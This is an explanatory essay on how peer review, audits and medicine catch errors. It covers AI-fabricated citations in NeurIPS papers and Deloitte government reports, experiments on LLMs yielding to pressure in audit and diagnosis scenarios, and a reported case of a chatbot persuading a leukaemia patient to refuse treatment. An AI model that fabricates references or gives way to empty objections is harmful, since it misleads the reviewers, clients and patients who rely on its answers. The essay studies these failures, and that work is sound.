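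Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found a much bigger problem. Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it cannot find there. They counted a reference as probably invented only if the work did not exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong, and ignored minor errors such as a wrong year. Roughly one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two such references, which would be about 265 papers for NeurIPS.

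GPTZero's page gives its total as 51 papers in one place and 53 in another. Its table has 51 different titles, 29 of which have two or more invented references. By the same measure, the newer count is about nine times as high.

This gap likely exists because GPTZero says it found hundreds of invented references but published only 100 that a person had confirmed. Its list is therefore a minimum, whereas Russinovich and colleagues estimated how common the problem is across whole conferences. The definitions do not explain the gap, since GPTZero also counts altered author lists and even paraphrased titles.

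False alarms may also account for part of the difference. In a paper with 50 references, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per reference would produce two or more false alarms about 5% of the time, enough to explain the whole one-in-twenty result. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested RefChecker on 104 references they had checked by hand. It caught 32 of the 33 bad ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Their test included mistakes in details such as the place of publication, which Russinovich and colleagues ignore, so this error rate does not carry over directly. The number of likely invented references also rose at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, which a constant rate of false alarms would not explain. The true number of NeurIPS papers is probably well above 53, but it could be well below 265.

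RefChecker cost about $0.04 a paper in one scan of a whole conference. At that price, NeurIPS could have scanned all 21,575 of its 2025 submissions for less than $900. Confirming the warnings is the expensive part, because fewer than half of the references that RefChecker flagged in Badalova and Mayr's test were bad. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), ICLR, another large AI conference, ran an automated check on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with references confirmed to be invented, but ICLR also reported many false alarms.

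Fabricated references also appear in other fields. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. The audit could not show that AI invented all of them, since some may come from businesses that sell fake papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in computing education research were ordinary citation errors. Even so, 2.3% of the papers at one 2026 conference had at least one invented reference.

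An invented reference does not make a paper's results wrong. The NeurIPS board made this point to Goldman, suggesting that an author might have given an AI a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The team behind one paper on GPTZero's list later supplied the reference they had meant to cite. An invented reference is mainly evidence that nobody checked it, not that an assistant was flattering anyone. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied references into their papers without checking them (Tay attributes it to a 2026 study called GhostCite).

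### Mistakes in the research itself

Errors in the mathematics or the results can do more damage. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and a machine learning journal. They told it to look only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It reported an average of 4.7 per paper. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of examples when it was about 300,000.

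The researchers themselves examined 316 of the mistakes the checker reported and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. All 316 came from papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision on other papers may differ. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held everywhere, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6).

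Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a mislabelled equation that a reviewer might reasonably have left alone. But the researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader. At NeurIPS, the average number of mistakes found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and it still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper. The study doesn't show whether AI-written text caused the increase. Submissions to these conferences also grew quickly over this period, so authors and reviewers may both have had less time per paper.

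### When reviewers use AI

Many reviewers now write their reports with AI help. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) covers more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three AI conferences. The researchers used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. By that measure, AI had helped write about 27% of reviews at the latest ICLR they studied, but about 3% of papers.

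On ICLR's ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviewers scored papers that people had written themselves 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Most of this difference between the two kinds of paper probably came from the mix of papers rather than favouritism toward machine-written text. When the researchers grouped papers by quality, using the score from a separate human review, AI-assisted reviewers were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous to the weakest papers and hardly more generous to good ones. AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones, so they benefited more often. There may still be some favouritism toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality, where the methods of analysis disagreed.

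The researchers also had GPT-4o write reviews without human help. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whether human reviewers had thought the paper was good or bad, so an editor would learn almost nothing from its scores. Reviewers who used AI as an aid did better, presumably because they corrected its judgment or used it only to write up their own.

At ICLR, a senior researcher called an area chair reads the reviews, writes a summary and recommends a decision. In 2025, up to 49% of these summaries showed signs of substantial AI use. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those with an AI-assisted summary had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, enough to turn a 50% chance into 55%. Area chairs do not seem to be copying a chatbot's verdict, though. When GPT-4o read the reviews for 230 papers and decided alone, it accepted 19%, whereas ICLR had accepted 47%.

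The generous scores are hard to call sycophancy, because the assistant's user is the reviewer, not the author, and the study did not record what reviewers asked for. A mild report might please a reviewer who wants to finish quickly, but it might also please one who thought the paper was fine.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones can be harsh. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four current models 200 papers that journals such as *Nature* and *Science* had published in 2026. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of their reviews. One model did so for every paper and another for only 17.5%, so the recommendation an author received would depend heavily on which model the reviewer used. Hamroun then planted one serious flaw in each paper. The table compares the results with those of the other planted-error tests.

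| Checker | Errors planted per paper | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* reviewers, 1998 | 8 | 25% |
| *BMJ* reviewers, Schroter and colleagues | 9 major | About 30% |
| GPT-5 checker, Bianchi and colleagues | 6 | 60% |
| Four AI reviewers, Hamroun | 1 | 17.0% to 60.5% |

The papers and errors differed too much for a fair comparison, but the better AI systems seem at least as good as a human reviewer at spotting specific mistakes. It is less clear whether they can tell an important flaw from a trivial one. King and Worthington found that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT as one of the judges, and models may favour writing that resembles their own. They also asked former editors to choose between the reviews, but Li doubts that the editors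 read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth.

The AAAI conference ran a larger test for 2026, adding one AI review to the human reviews of each of nearly 23,000 papers. Authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but said the main faults of the AI reviews were weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. A long list of small complaints can cause an editor to miss a serious objection.

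### Whether AI reviewers give way to authors

At many conferences, authors can respond to their reviews before the decision. A rebuttal should correct a reviewer's misunderstandings, but some only pressure the reviewer to change their mind. Pulipaka and colleagues found that AI assistants often give in when a user keeps pushing. So if a reviewer pastes a rebuttal into a chatbot and asks whether the objection still stands, the chatbot might give the answer the author wants.

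Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in practice. Li searched for research on AI reviewing and found no study of its effect on a standard review cycle, in which authors must answer every point. At AAAI, authors could ignore the AI review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean cite earlier research in which 75% to 81% of reviews stayed the same after the rebuttal. That figure does not separate human reviewers from AI-assisted ones, or reviewers who stood firm against weak replies from those who ignored good ones.

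A direct test would give an AI reviewer papers with planted flaws. When the reviewer caught a flaw, the researchers would send it a confident rebuttal with no new argument. When it raised a mistaken objection, they would send an equally confident rebuttal with a correct explanation. A sound reviewer would keep its valid objections and drop the mistaken ones. A reviewer that dropped both kinds would be deferring to the author, and one that kept both would be failing to correct its mistakes.

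Conferences are already making such a test possible. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, planned to give authors an AI review alongside the human ones in November 2026, just before the rebuttal period, according to its *Call for Papers*.

### Making authors answerable

Since reviewers have little reason to look harder, another approach is to give authors more to lose. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The conference made five changes:

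- An author can submit at most five papers.
- Reviewers see the authors' names.
- Every submission is public.
- An author must explain the paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, and the conference expects them to disclose how.

Public submission makes up for some of peer review's weaknesses. Anyone who has worked on the same problem can read the proof before the committee decides, including a rival who wants to find a flaw in it. A named author who posts a careless proof also risks embarrassment, even if the committee rejects it. But the rules don't reward outsiders for reading submissions, so obscure papers may get no scrutiny beyond the usual reviewers.

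Removing anonymity also has a drawback. In the 1998 *BMJ* experiment, reviewers who could not see the authors' names found about as many errors as those who could, but they were less likely to recommend rejection. If the same holds for mathematics, which is far from certain, STOC reviewers will find nearly as many errors when they can see the names, but the conference may accept different papers.

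STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of about 20 to 30 minutes that shows at least one author presenting. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video tests whether the author understands the work, not whether the work is correct. A fluent speaker can present a flawed proof, and reviewers may reject a correct proof because its author cannot explain it. The video could still prevent some errors, because an author who has to explain each step may notice a gap in an argument she had accepted from an AI assistant without checking.

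Watching the videos also takes time. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. Watching every video once, at 25 minutes each, would take almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. A limit of five papers per author restrains people who submit in bulk, but it cannot stop growth from new authors.

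If authors and reviewers all use AI, they risk missing the same mistakes. Suppose an author corrects every mistake her AI checker finds, and it finds 60% of those in her draft, as in the test by Bianchi and colleagues. A human reviewer who independently catches 25% of the remaining mistakes leaves 30% of the original total. A reviewer who only runs the same checker again will find few new ones, so nearly 40% remain. That is still better than the 75% the human reviewer would have left in an unchecked draft, but almost all of the improvement comes from the author's own check.

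## Audits and paid assurance reports

Companies and governments hire auditors to check their accounts. An auditor compares the figures with evidence such as bank records and contracts, then gives an opinion on whether readers can rely on them. Accounting firms also sell assurance reviews, which check other things in a similar way, such as whether a computer system follows the law. Unlike most peer reviewers, auditors are paid to look for mistakes, and they can ask to see the records behind a claim.

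The profession expects auditors to practise *professional scepticism*: keeping a questioning mind and judging the evidence critically, without assuming that a client's managers are either honest or dishonest. Suppose a manager says that a customer will soon pay a large overdue bill. The auditor should ask why, but the manager's answer is not enough. Wang (2026) explains in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* that auditing standards call for other evidence to support the answer, such as a signed payment plan.

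The main weakness of this arrangement is that the organization under review usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds a flaw may therefore lose a client, whereas an opposing party in a lawsuit has a reason to look for flaws because missing one may lose the case. Keeping the fee the same whatever the auditor concludes does not fully solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favourable report.

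### Deloitte's review of the welfare penalty system

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, to review a computer system that automatically penalizes job seekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The department paid A$440,000 for independent advice on whether its own system was working as intended. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes the review as advisory work that was not subject to Australian auditing standards.

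The department looked at the footnotes before it published the report. Emails later released by DEWR (2025) show that on July 1, 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems: nine broken links and three missing or misplaced page numbers. Several of the cited sources did not exist, but the official did not ask whether they were real.

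Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book he had never heard of. He said in an interview published in Newsday (2025) that he knew at once the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

According to a second set of letters and emails from DEWR (2025), a journalist asked the department on August 22 about two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, an article that also seemed not to exist, and a real article by Terry Carney that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title. The department forwarded the questions to Deloitte and demanded an answer that day.

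On August 27 the journalist asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a court case about an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. Deloitte's report quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the decision. The judge's name is Davies, her order has no such paragraphs, and the case number in the report belongs to an unrelated migration case. Rudge thought this was worse than the fake books, because it misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report.

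Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of September 2, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. According to the letter, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool near the end of the project to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. They had reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. Deloitte also wrote that it had told DEWR the cause. DEWR replied that nobody had told it AI had caused the errors, and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. In October Deloitte (2025) apologized and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

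The citations were fabricated, but nothing in the letters suggests sycophancy. Deloitte's staff asked the tools to tidy up references and shorten a text, so there was no opinion for the tools to agree with. The review does not seem to have been flattering to the department either, since it identified problems that needed urgent action.

Rudge had little to gain from finding the errors, and he found the first one partly by luck, because the AI had used the name of someone whose work he knew. Job seekers whose payments the system had stopped had the most reason to challenge the review. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had just found such cancellations unlawful. But job seekers had no formal role in checking the review, and few could have recognized a fake law book.

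### Whether the findings still stood

Deloitte sent the department corrected versions on September 26 and wrote that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. That claim is plausible for the technical parts, because the evidence for a fault in computer code does not come from a law professor's book.

Rudge was not persuaded. In comments to *The Guardian*, repeated in Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, he noted that Deloitte had replaced single fake references with several real ones. To him, this suggested that the original claims were not based on any particular source. He told the Associated Press that his colleagues' work had been used as "tokens of legitimacy" without being read.

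The department's own check of the references gives him some support. Deloitte suggested replacing an invented article about lessons from the social security system with a real article by the same author about how the information commissioner's office is organized. It is hard to see how both could support the same sentence equally well. The officials also found that the report cited nonexistent sections of a social security law, 42UC to 42UO, which is embarrassing in a review of whether a system follows the law. They marked 13 of the 45 references on one list for review, although some had only a wrong date or name.

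Deloitte's team may have reached its conclusions from interviews and computer code, then added academic references afterwards. In that case the findings could still hold, as Deloitte said, but the references would have misled readers about how much research supported them.

Deloitte repaid about A$98,000, and the partner responsible for the report was leaving by December 2025, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page lists another corrected version in February 2026, after the September corrections.

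### Similar reports in Canada and Western Australia

In November 2025 *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that a 526-page health staffing plan by Deloitte's Canadian firm for Newfoundland and Labrador also contained at least four citations to papers that did not exist. The plan had cost nearly C$1.6 million. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes one citation that named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, and six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. The plan cited some of the invented papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness, but Deloitte again stood by its recommendations.

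In May 2026 the province's accounting regulator declined to investigate a resident's complaint, because it oversees Deloitte's accounting firm but not the consulting company the government had hired. Clients who trust Deloitte's name because of its audits may not notice the difference. Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* also describes emails in which government staff listed Deloitte among those who had approved a draft reply to the press. The health department says it consulted the firm only about the timing of its review. Once a government has published a report it paid for, both the government and the consultant would prefer the errors to look small.

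In October 2026 Western Australia asked Deloitte to refund the A$166,000 it had paid for a study on merging universities. A Reddit user had first pointed out invented references in the study. *Guardian Australia* then found that two costs in the appendix totalled A$659 million, not the A$399 million the report gave (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). The government said it had been told that the errors did not change the findings.

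Outsiders found the errors in all three reports. But the public never hears about a fake reference that a client catches in a draft, just as it never hears about briefs that lawyers quietly withdraw.

### Changing whom the auditor answers to

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, offers much better evidence about how an auditor's incentives affect the results. The state requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and sends a report to the state regulator. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, although the regulator could disqualify dishonest ones and an audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, which was too little to cover proper measurements at most of them, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

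Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
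- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some of the other plants late in the second year, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for suspended particles, such as soot and dust, in the smoke from the plants' boilers. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

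| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old system, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also polluted less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

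A hypothetical calculation shows why the changes work better together. Suppose an honest report of a violation has a 50% chance of losing the auditor a client worth 100,000 rupees in future fees, for an average cost of 50,000 rupees. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor 400,000 rupees in lost business, lying costs only 20,000 on average, so the auditor lies. Assigning auditors at random removes the cost of honesty, but the plant can still make lying profitable with a bribe of more than 20,000 rupees. If back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 20%, the bribe has to exceed 80,000.

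Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately because they introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The new system did not eliminate false reports, as the last row of the table shows.

Gujarat's auditors became more truthful even though no opponent was arguing against the plants. They answered to someone who wanted accurate figures and could check them by measuring the same chimney again. The economists' models described earlier predict this, since an employer who can reward accuracy directly has less need for two opposing advocates. Accuracy is much harder to reward when the question is whether a legal argument leaves out something important, because no instrument can measure the answer.

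References are easier to test. A client could pay an outsider to look up a random sample of them before accepting a report. If one reference in ten were fake, a sample of 20 would include at least one fake about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

### Auditors who distrust AI

Auditors now use AI in their own work too. In June 2025 Britain's accounting regulator warned that the four largest firms were not monitoring how it affected the quality of their audits (Paoli 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, found that auditors' distrust of AI can help a client get away with a doubtful figure, even though scepticism is part of an auditor's job.

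In *Study*, Moone (2026) describes two experiments with experienced auditors recruited through firms in the Netherlands. In the first, some participants wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest, which often included data analysis and IT. All then reviewed a client's estimate of an asset's value. The estimate depended on a discount rate, which converts future income into its value today. A payment of $1 million in ten years is worth about $463,000 today at a rate of 8%, but $558,000 at 6%, so a small change in the rate can make a company look considerably richer.

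The client's managers had proposed a rate that favoured the company too much, and a valuation specialist always told the auditor so. The specialist's advice differed only in how heavily it relied on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice when it relied heavily on AI, and rated the specialist as less competent. As a result, they were more willing to accept the managers' estimate. This effect disappeared among auditors who had written about their strengths.

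The second experiment added a group who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-supported advice more weight than this group did. Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors were protecting their self-regard, because the advice reminded them of skills they lacked.

An auditor who rejects a warning because it came from AI has to rely more on the explanation of the client, who has a stake in the answer. Distrust of AI may therefore weaken scepticism toward the client. But the specialist in these experiments was always right, so the results don't show whether the more confident auditors would also have accepted bad advice from AI. That would be the greater danger if the AI had sided with the client.

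### Testing an assistant in an auditor's role

In an experiment published in November 2026, Wang tested whether AI gives in to pressure during an audit. Nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, each played an assistant to a senior auditor at a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the auditors had expected $1.95 million. Managers attributed the $1.1 million difference to payment plans with two customers, worth $550,000 each. The documents supported only one plan, so the best estimate was $1.4 million.

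After the model gave its estimate, it received a message saying the figure was too high or too low. The message came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague or the client's chief financial officer, and contained no new evidence. Under auditing standards, such a message should not change the estimate.

None of the nine models gave in significantly when the client's finance chief wanted a lower figure, which would have made profits look better. Two models, both with freely downloadable weights, did when the partner asked for one. When models changed their answers, they mostly moved to a higher, more cautious estimate, and mostly in response to the partner or the colleague.

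Some messages also hinted at a reward for the human auditor, such as a job with the client. This made the models less likely to give in, and most referred the matter to someone more senior. Nearly all did so when the client made the offer, but only some did when the partner hinted at a promotion. The models seem to detect pressure from a client more readily than pressure from within the audit firm.

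Human auditors did worse in some earlier experiments that Wang describes. Instructions from a partner led junior auditors to accept a higher balance for a misstated account, and pressure from clients reduced the corrections that auditors proposed. The comparison is loose because the partner in one of those experiments gave an explicit instruction, while the partner in Wang's study only disagreed and asked the model to reconsider.

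Wang's results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Each challenger sent one message and gave no reasons, while a real finance chief could offer a plausible story and keep pressing. The rules were also unusually clear, since auditors learn that a client's opinion is not evidence, while an assistant helping a landlord or a chief executive has no such rule.

The direction of an error also affects whether anyone is likely to challenge it. If a model raises its estimate to suit a partner, the client has a reason to object because the higher figure reduces its reported profit. If the model lowers the estimate to suit a partner who wants to keep the client, neither the partner nor the client has a reason to object. Investors who may later rely on the accounts do, but they are not present when the auditor settles on the figure.

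## Medicine, where nobody argues the other side

Unlike investors, who are absent when an auditor settles on a figure, a patient is usually present when her doctor makes a diagnosis. But she can rarely judge it, and nobody else has the job of arguing against it.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells her doctor that she gets breathless on the stairs and coughs at night. He types her symptoms into an AI assistant, adds that this looks like late-onset asthma, and asks for a treatment plan. The assistant agrees and suggests an inhaler and a short course of steroid tablets. A pharmacist checks the doses and looks for interactions with her other medicines. Her insurer pays without question because the drugs are cheap. In fact she has heart failure, and the steroids make it worse by causing her body to retain fluid.

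Everyone in this story wants the patient to get better, and nobody gains by proving the doctor wrong. The pharmacist does look for mistakes, but she takes the diagnosis as given and checks whether the drugs are safe for a woman with asthma.

### Substitutes for an opponent

Medicine has several partial substitutes for an opposing party. They differ most in when they act.

| Check | When it acts | Who has a reason to find fault |
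|---|---|---|
| Second reading of a scan or tissue sample | Usually before treatment | A colleague with no stake in the answer |
| Pharmacist's check | Before the first dose | A pharmacist who shares responsibility for the prescription |
| Case conference | Before treatment, or after a death | Colleagues, who may hesitate to embarrass each other |
| Insurer's approval | Before expensive care | The insurer, which saves money by refusing |
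| Autopsy | After death | A pathologist, who is usually neutral |
| Malpractice suit | After harm, often by years | The patient and her lawyer |

The insurer comes closest to an opponent who acts in time, but its aim is to limit spending, not to catch errors. It would approve the cheap inhaler and might refuse the heart scan that would expose the mistake. KFF, a health policy research group, counted nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023 under Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose. Insurers refused 3.2 million of them. Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the refusals, but 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, but the success rate still suggests that insurers often object to sound care.

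Malpractice suits are a true adversarial check, but they are rare. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared New York hospital records with legal claims and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a claim. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert et al., 2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims. These took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and 37% involved no medical error. The threat of a suit may still make doctors more careful, but it can also lead them to order tests that protect themselves more than the patient.

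Autopsies show how much the earlier checks miss. Shojania and colleagues pooled 53 sets of autopsies in *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (2003). In the typical set, doctors had missed a major diagnosis in 23.5% of cases, and in 9% of cases the error might have affected the patient's survival. Hospitals tend to choose puzzling deaths for autopsy, so the rate among all patients is probably lower.

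### Assistants that accept a false premise

Medical tests of sycophancy have used both absurd and plausible requests. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, started with absurd requests. They told five language models that a drug had a newly discovered side effect and asked for a note advising people to take another drug instead. The two drugs were the same substance under its brand name and its generic name, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen.

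The models could match the two names when asked directly, yet the GPT models wrote the misleading note every time. The most resistant model, a version of Meta's Llama, complied in 42% of cases. Chen and colleagues then told the models that they could refuse and that they should first recall the facts about the drugs. With both instructions, the GPT models refused and gave the right reason in up to 94% of cases. Further training on illogical requests raised the refusal rate to nearly 100%.

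The models in that test are old, and the result partly reflects obedience. The person asking made a false assumption but did not defend it or seem attached to it. The study is better evidence that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, as also happened when models left their judgment of a personal dispute out of the reply.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, simulated something closer to a real consultation. They gave nine models 1,391 cases, rewritten so that the patient describes the symptoms, and asked for a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Another model then played the patient for three more turns, insisting on a particular disease without adding any symptom or test result. The disease was sometimes the correct diagnosis, sometimes a similar or unrelated disease, and sometimes an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome".

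When the patient's belief was wrong, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong belief resembled the right answer. The table shows two results for four of the models. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient named a similar disease | Adopted an invented disease |
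|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Many of the changes in the first column were to a third disease that the patient had not mentioned. When the patient suggested a similar disease, GPT-5.6 Luna switched to it in only 15.7% of conversations. It also dropped 19.5% of its most confident diagnoses after the patient asked a neutral question, so it is somewhat unstable even without pressure.

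A change of diagnosis can be a correction, because the first answer was often wrong on the harder cases, so accuracy on the exam-style cases measures the damage better. On those cases, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points after the patient pressed for a similar disease, and by about 12 points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

How the patient objected mattered a great deal. Models did worst with a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of dismissive doctors, adopting that patient's belief in 43% of conversations. They still changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time when a patient expressed mild doubt and named no disease. When fully confident, MedGemma dropped its answer in 1.9% of conversations after a neutral question and in 26.7% after an empty objection. An opponent is useful when only good objections change the answer, but these models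 often gave way to empty ones.

The simulated patients used more medical vocabulary than most people would, and Manoranjan and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Other studies, such as *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), test how models respond to users who claim medical authority. A model's deference to a doctor is harder to score because the doctor's suggestion is often right.

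Manoranjan and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report about Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. An AI persuaded him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study that the AI had cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he changed his mind it was too late to save him. Like Dela Torre's lawyer, Riley's doctors could advise but not decide. That is right in medicine, because an adult may refuse treatment, but it means that no outside check could have overruled the chatbot's advice.

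Sycophancy can also do harm when the assistant makes no diagnosis. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given him HIV. An agreeable model may list unlikely ways it could happen and then soothe him, which can strengthen the fear. A skilled clinician would treat him by disagreeing and trying to disprove the fear. This account rests on clinical reasoning, without measurements.

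### Doctors who defer to the AI

An over-reliant doctor adopts the assistant's mistakes, which is a different problem from sycophancy, where the assistant adopts the doctor's.

Dratsch and colleagues measured over-reliance on AI in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They showed 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggested rating. The researchers said the suggestions came from an AI, but they had chosen them themselves and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but still fell from 82% to 46%.

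Explanations do not seem to solve this. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to find the cause of patients' breathing failure. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When they could also see which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though the highlighted areas were often irrelevant. The difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

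*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors were given six cases and access to ChatGPT's advice. For half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

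In all three trials the researchers fixed the advice in advance, so the doctors could not sway it. In practice both problems can happen in one conversation. The doctor in the asthma example suggested the diagnosis, the assistant agreed, and he may well have counted its agreement as a second opinion.

Suppose his hunches are right 70% of the time. An independent assistant confirms 90% of his right hunches and 20% of his wrong ones, so he should be 91% sure after it agrees. A sycophantic assistant confirms 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so its agreement should raise his confidence only to 79%. If he mistakes the second assistant for the first, he will treat a one-in-five chance of error as a one-in-eleven chance, and may skip the heart scan.

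### Colleagues who do find errors

Some cooperative checks in medicine work well, which is evidence against the idea that finding mistakes takes an opponent. In *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (1999), Leape and colleagues had a senior pharmacist join the doctors as they visited patients. Harm from preventable prescribing errors fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days. The doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. She had no reason to want the doctors to be wrong, but she met the other four conditions for a good check: she saw the patient's records, knew more about drugs than the doctors did, spoke before anyone gave the dose, and spoke to people who could change the order immediately.

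Second readings also help. Taylor and Potts combined studies of breast screening in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008). When two people read each X-ray, with a further review to settle disagreements, the odds of detecting a cancer rose by about 8% and the odds of calling a woman back for more tests fell by about 6%, so the improvement wasn't only a result of greater caution.

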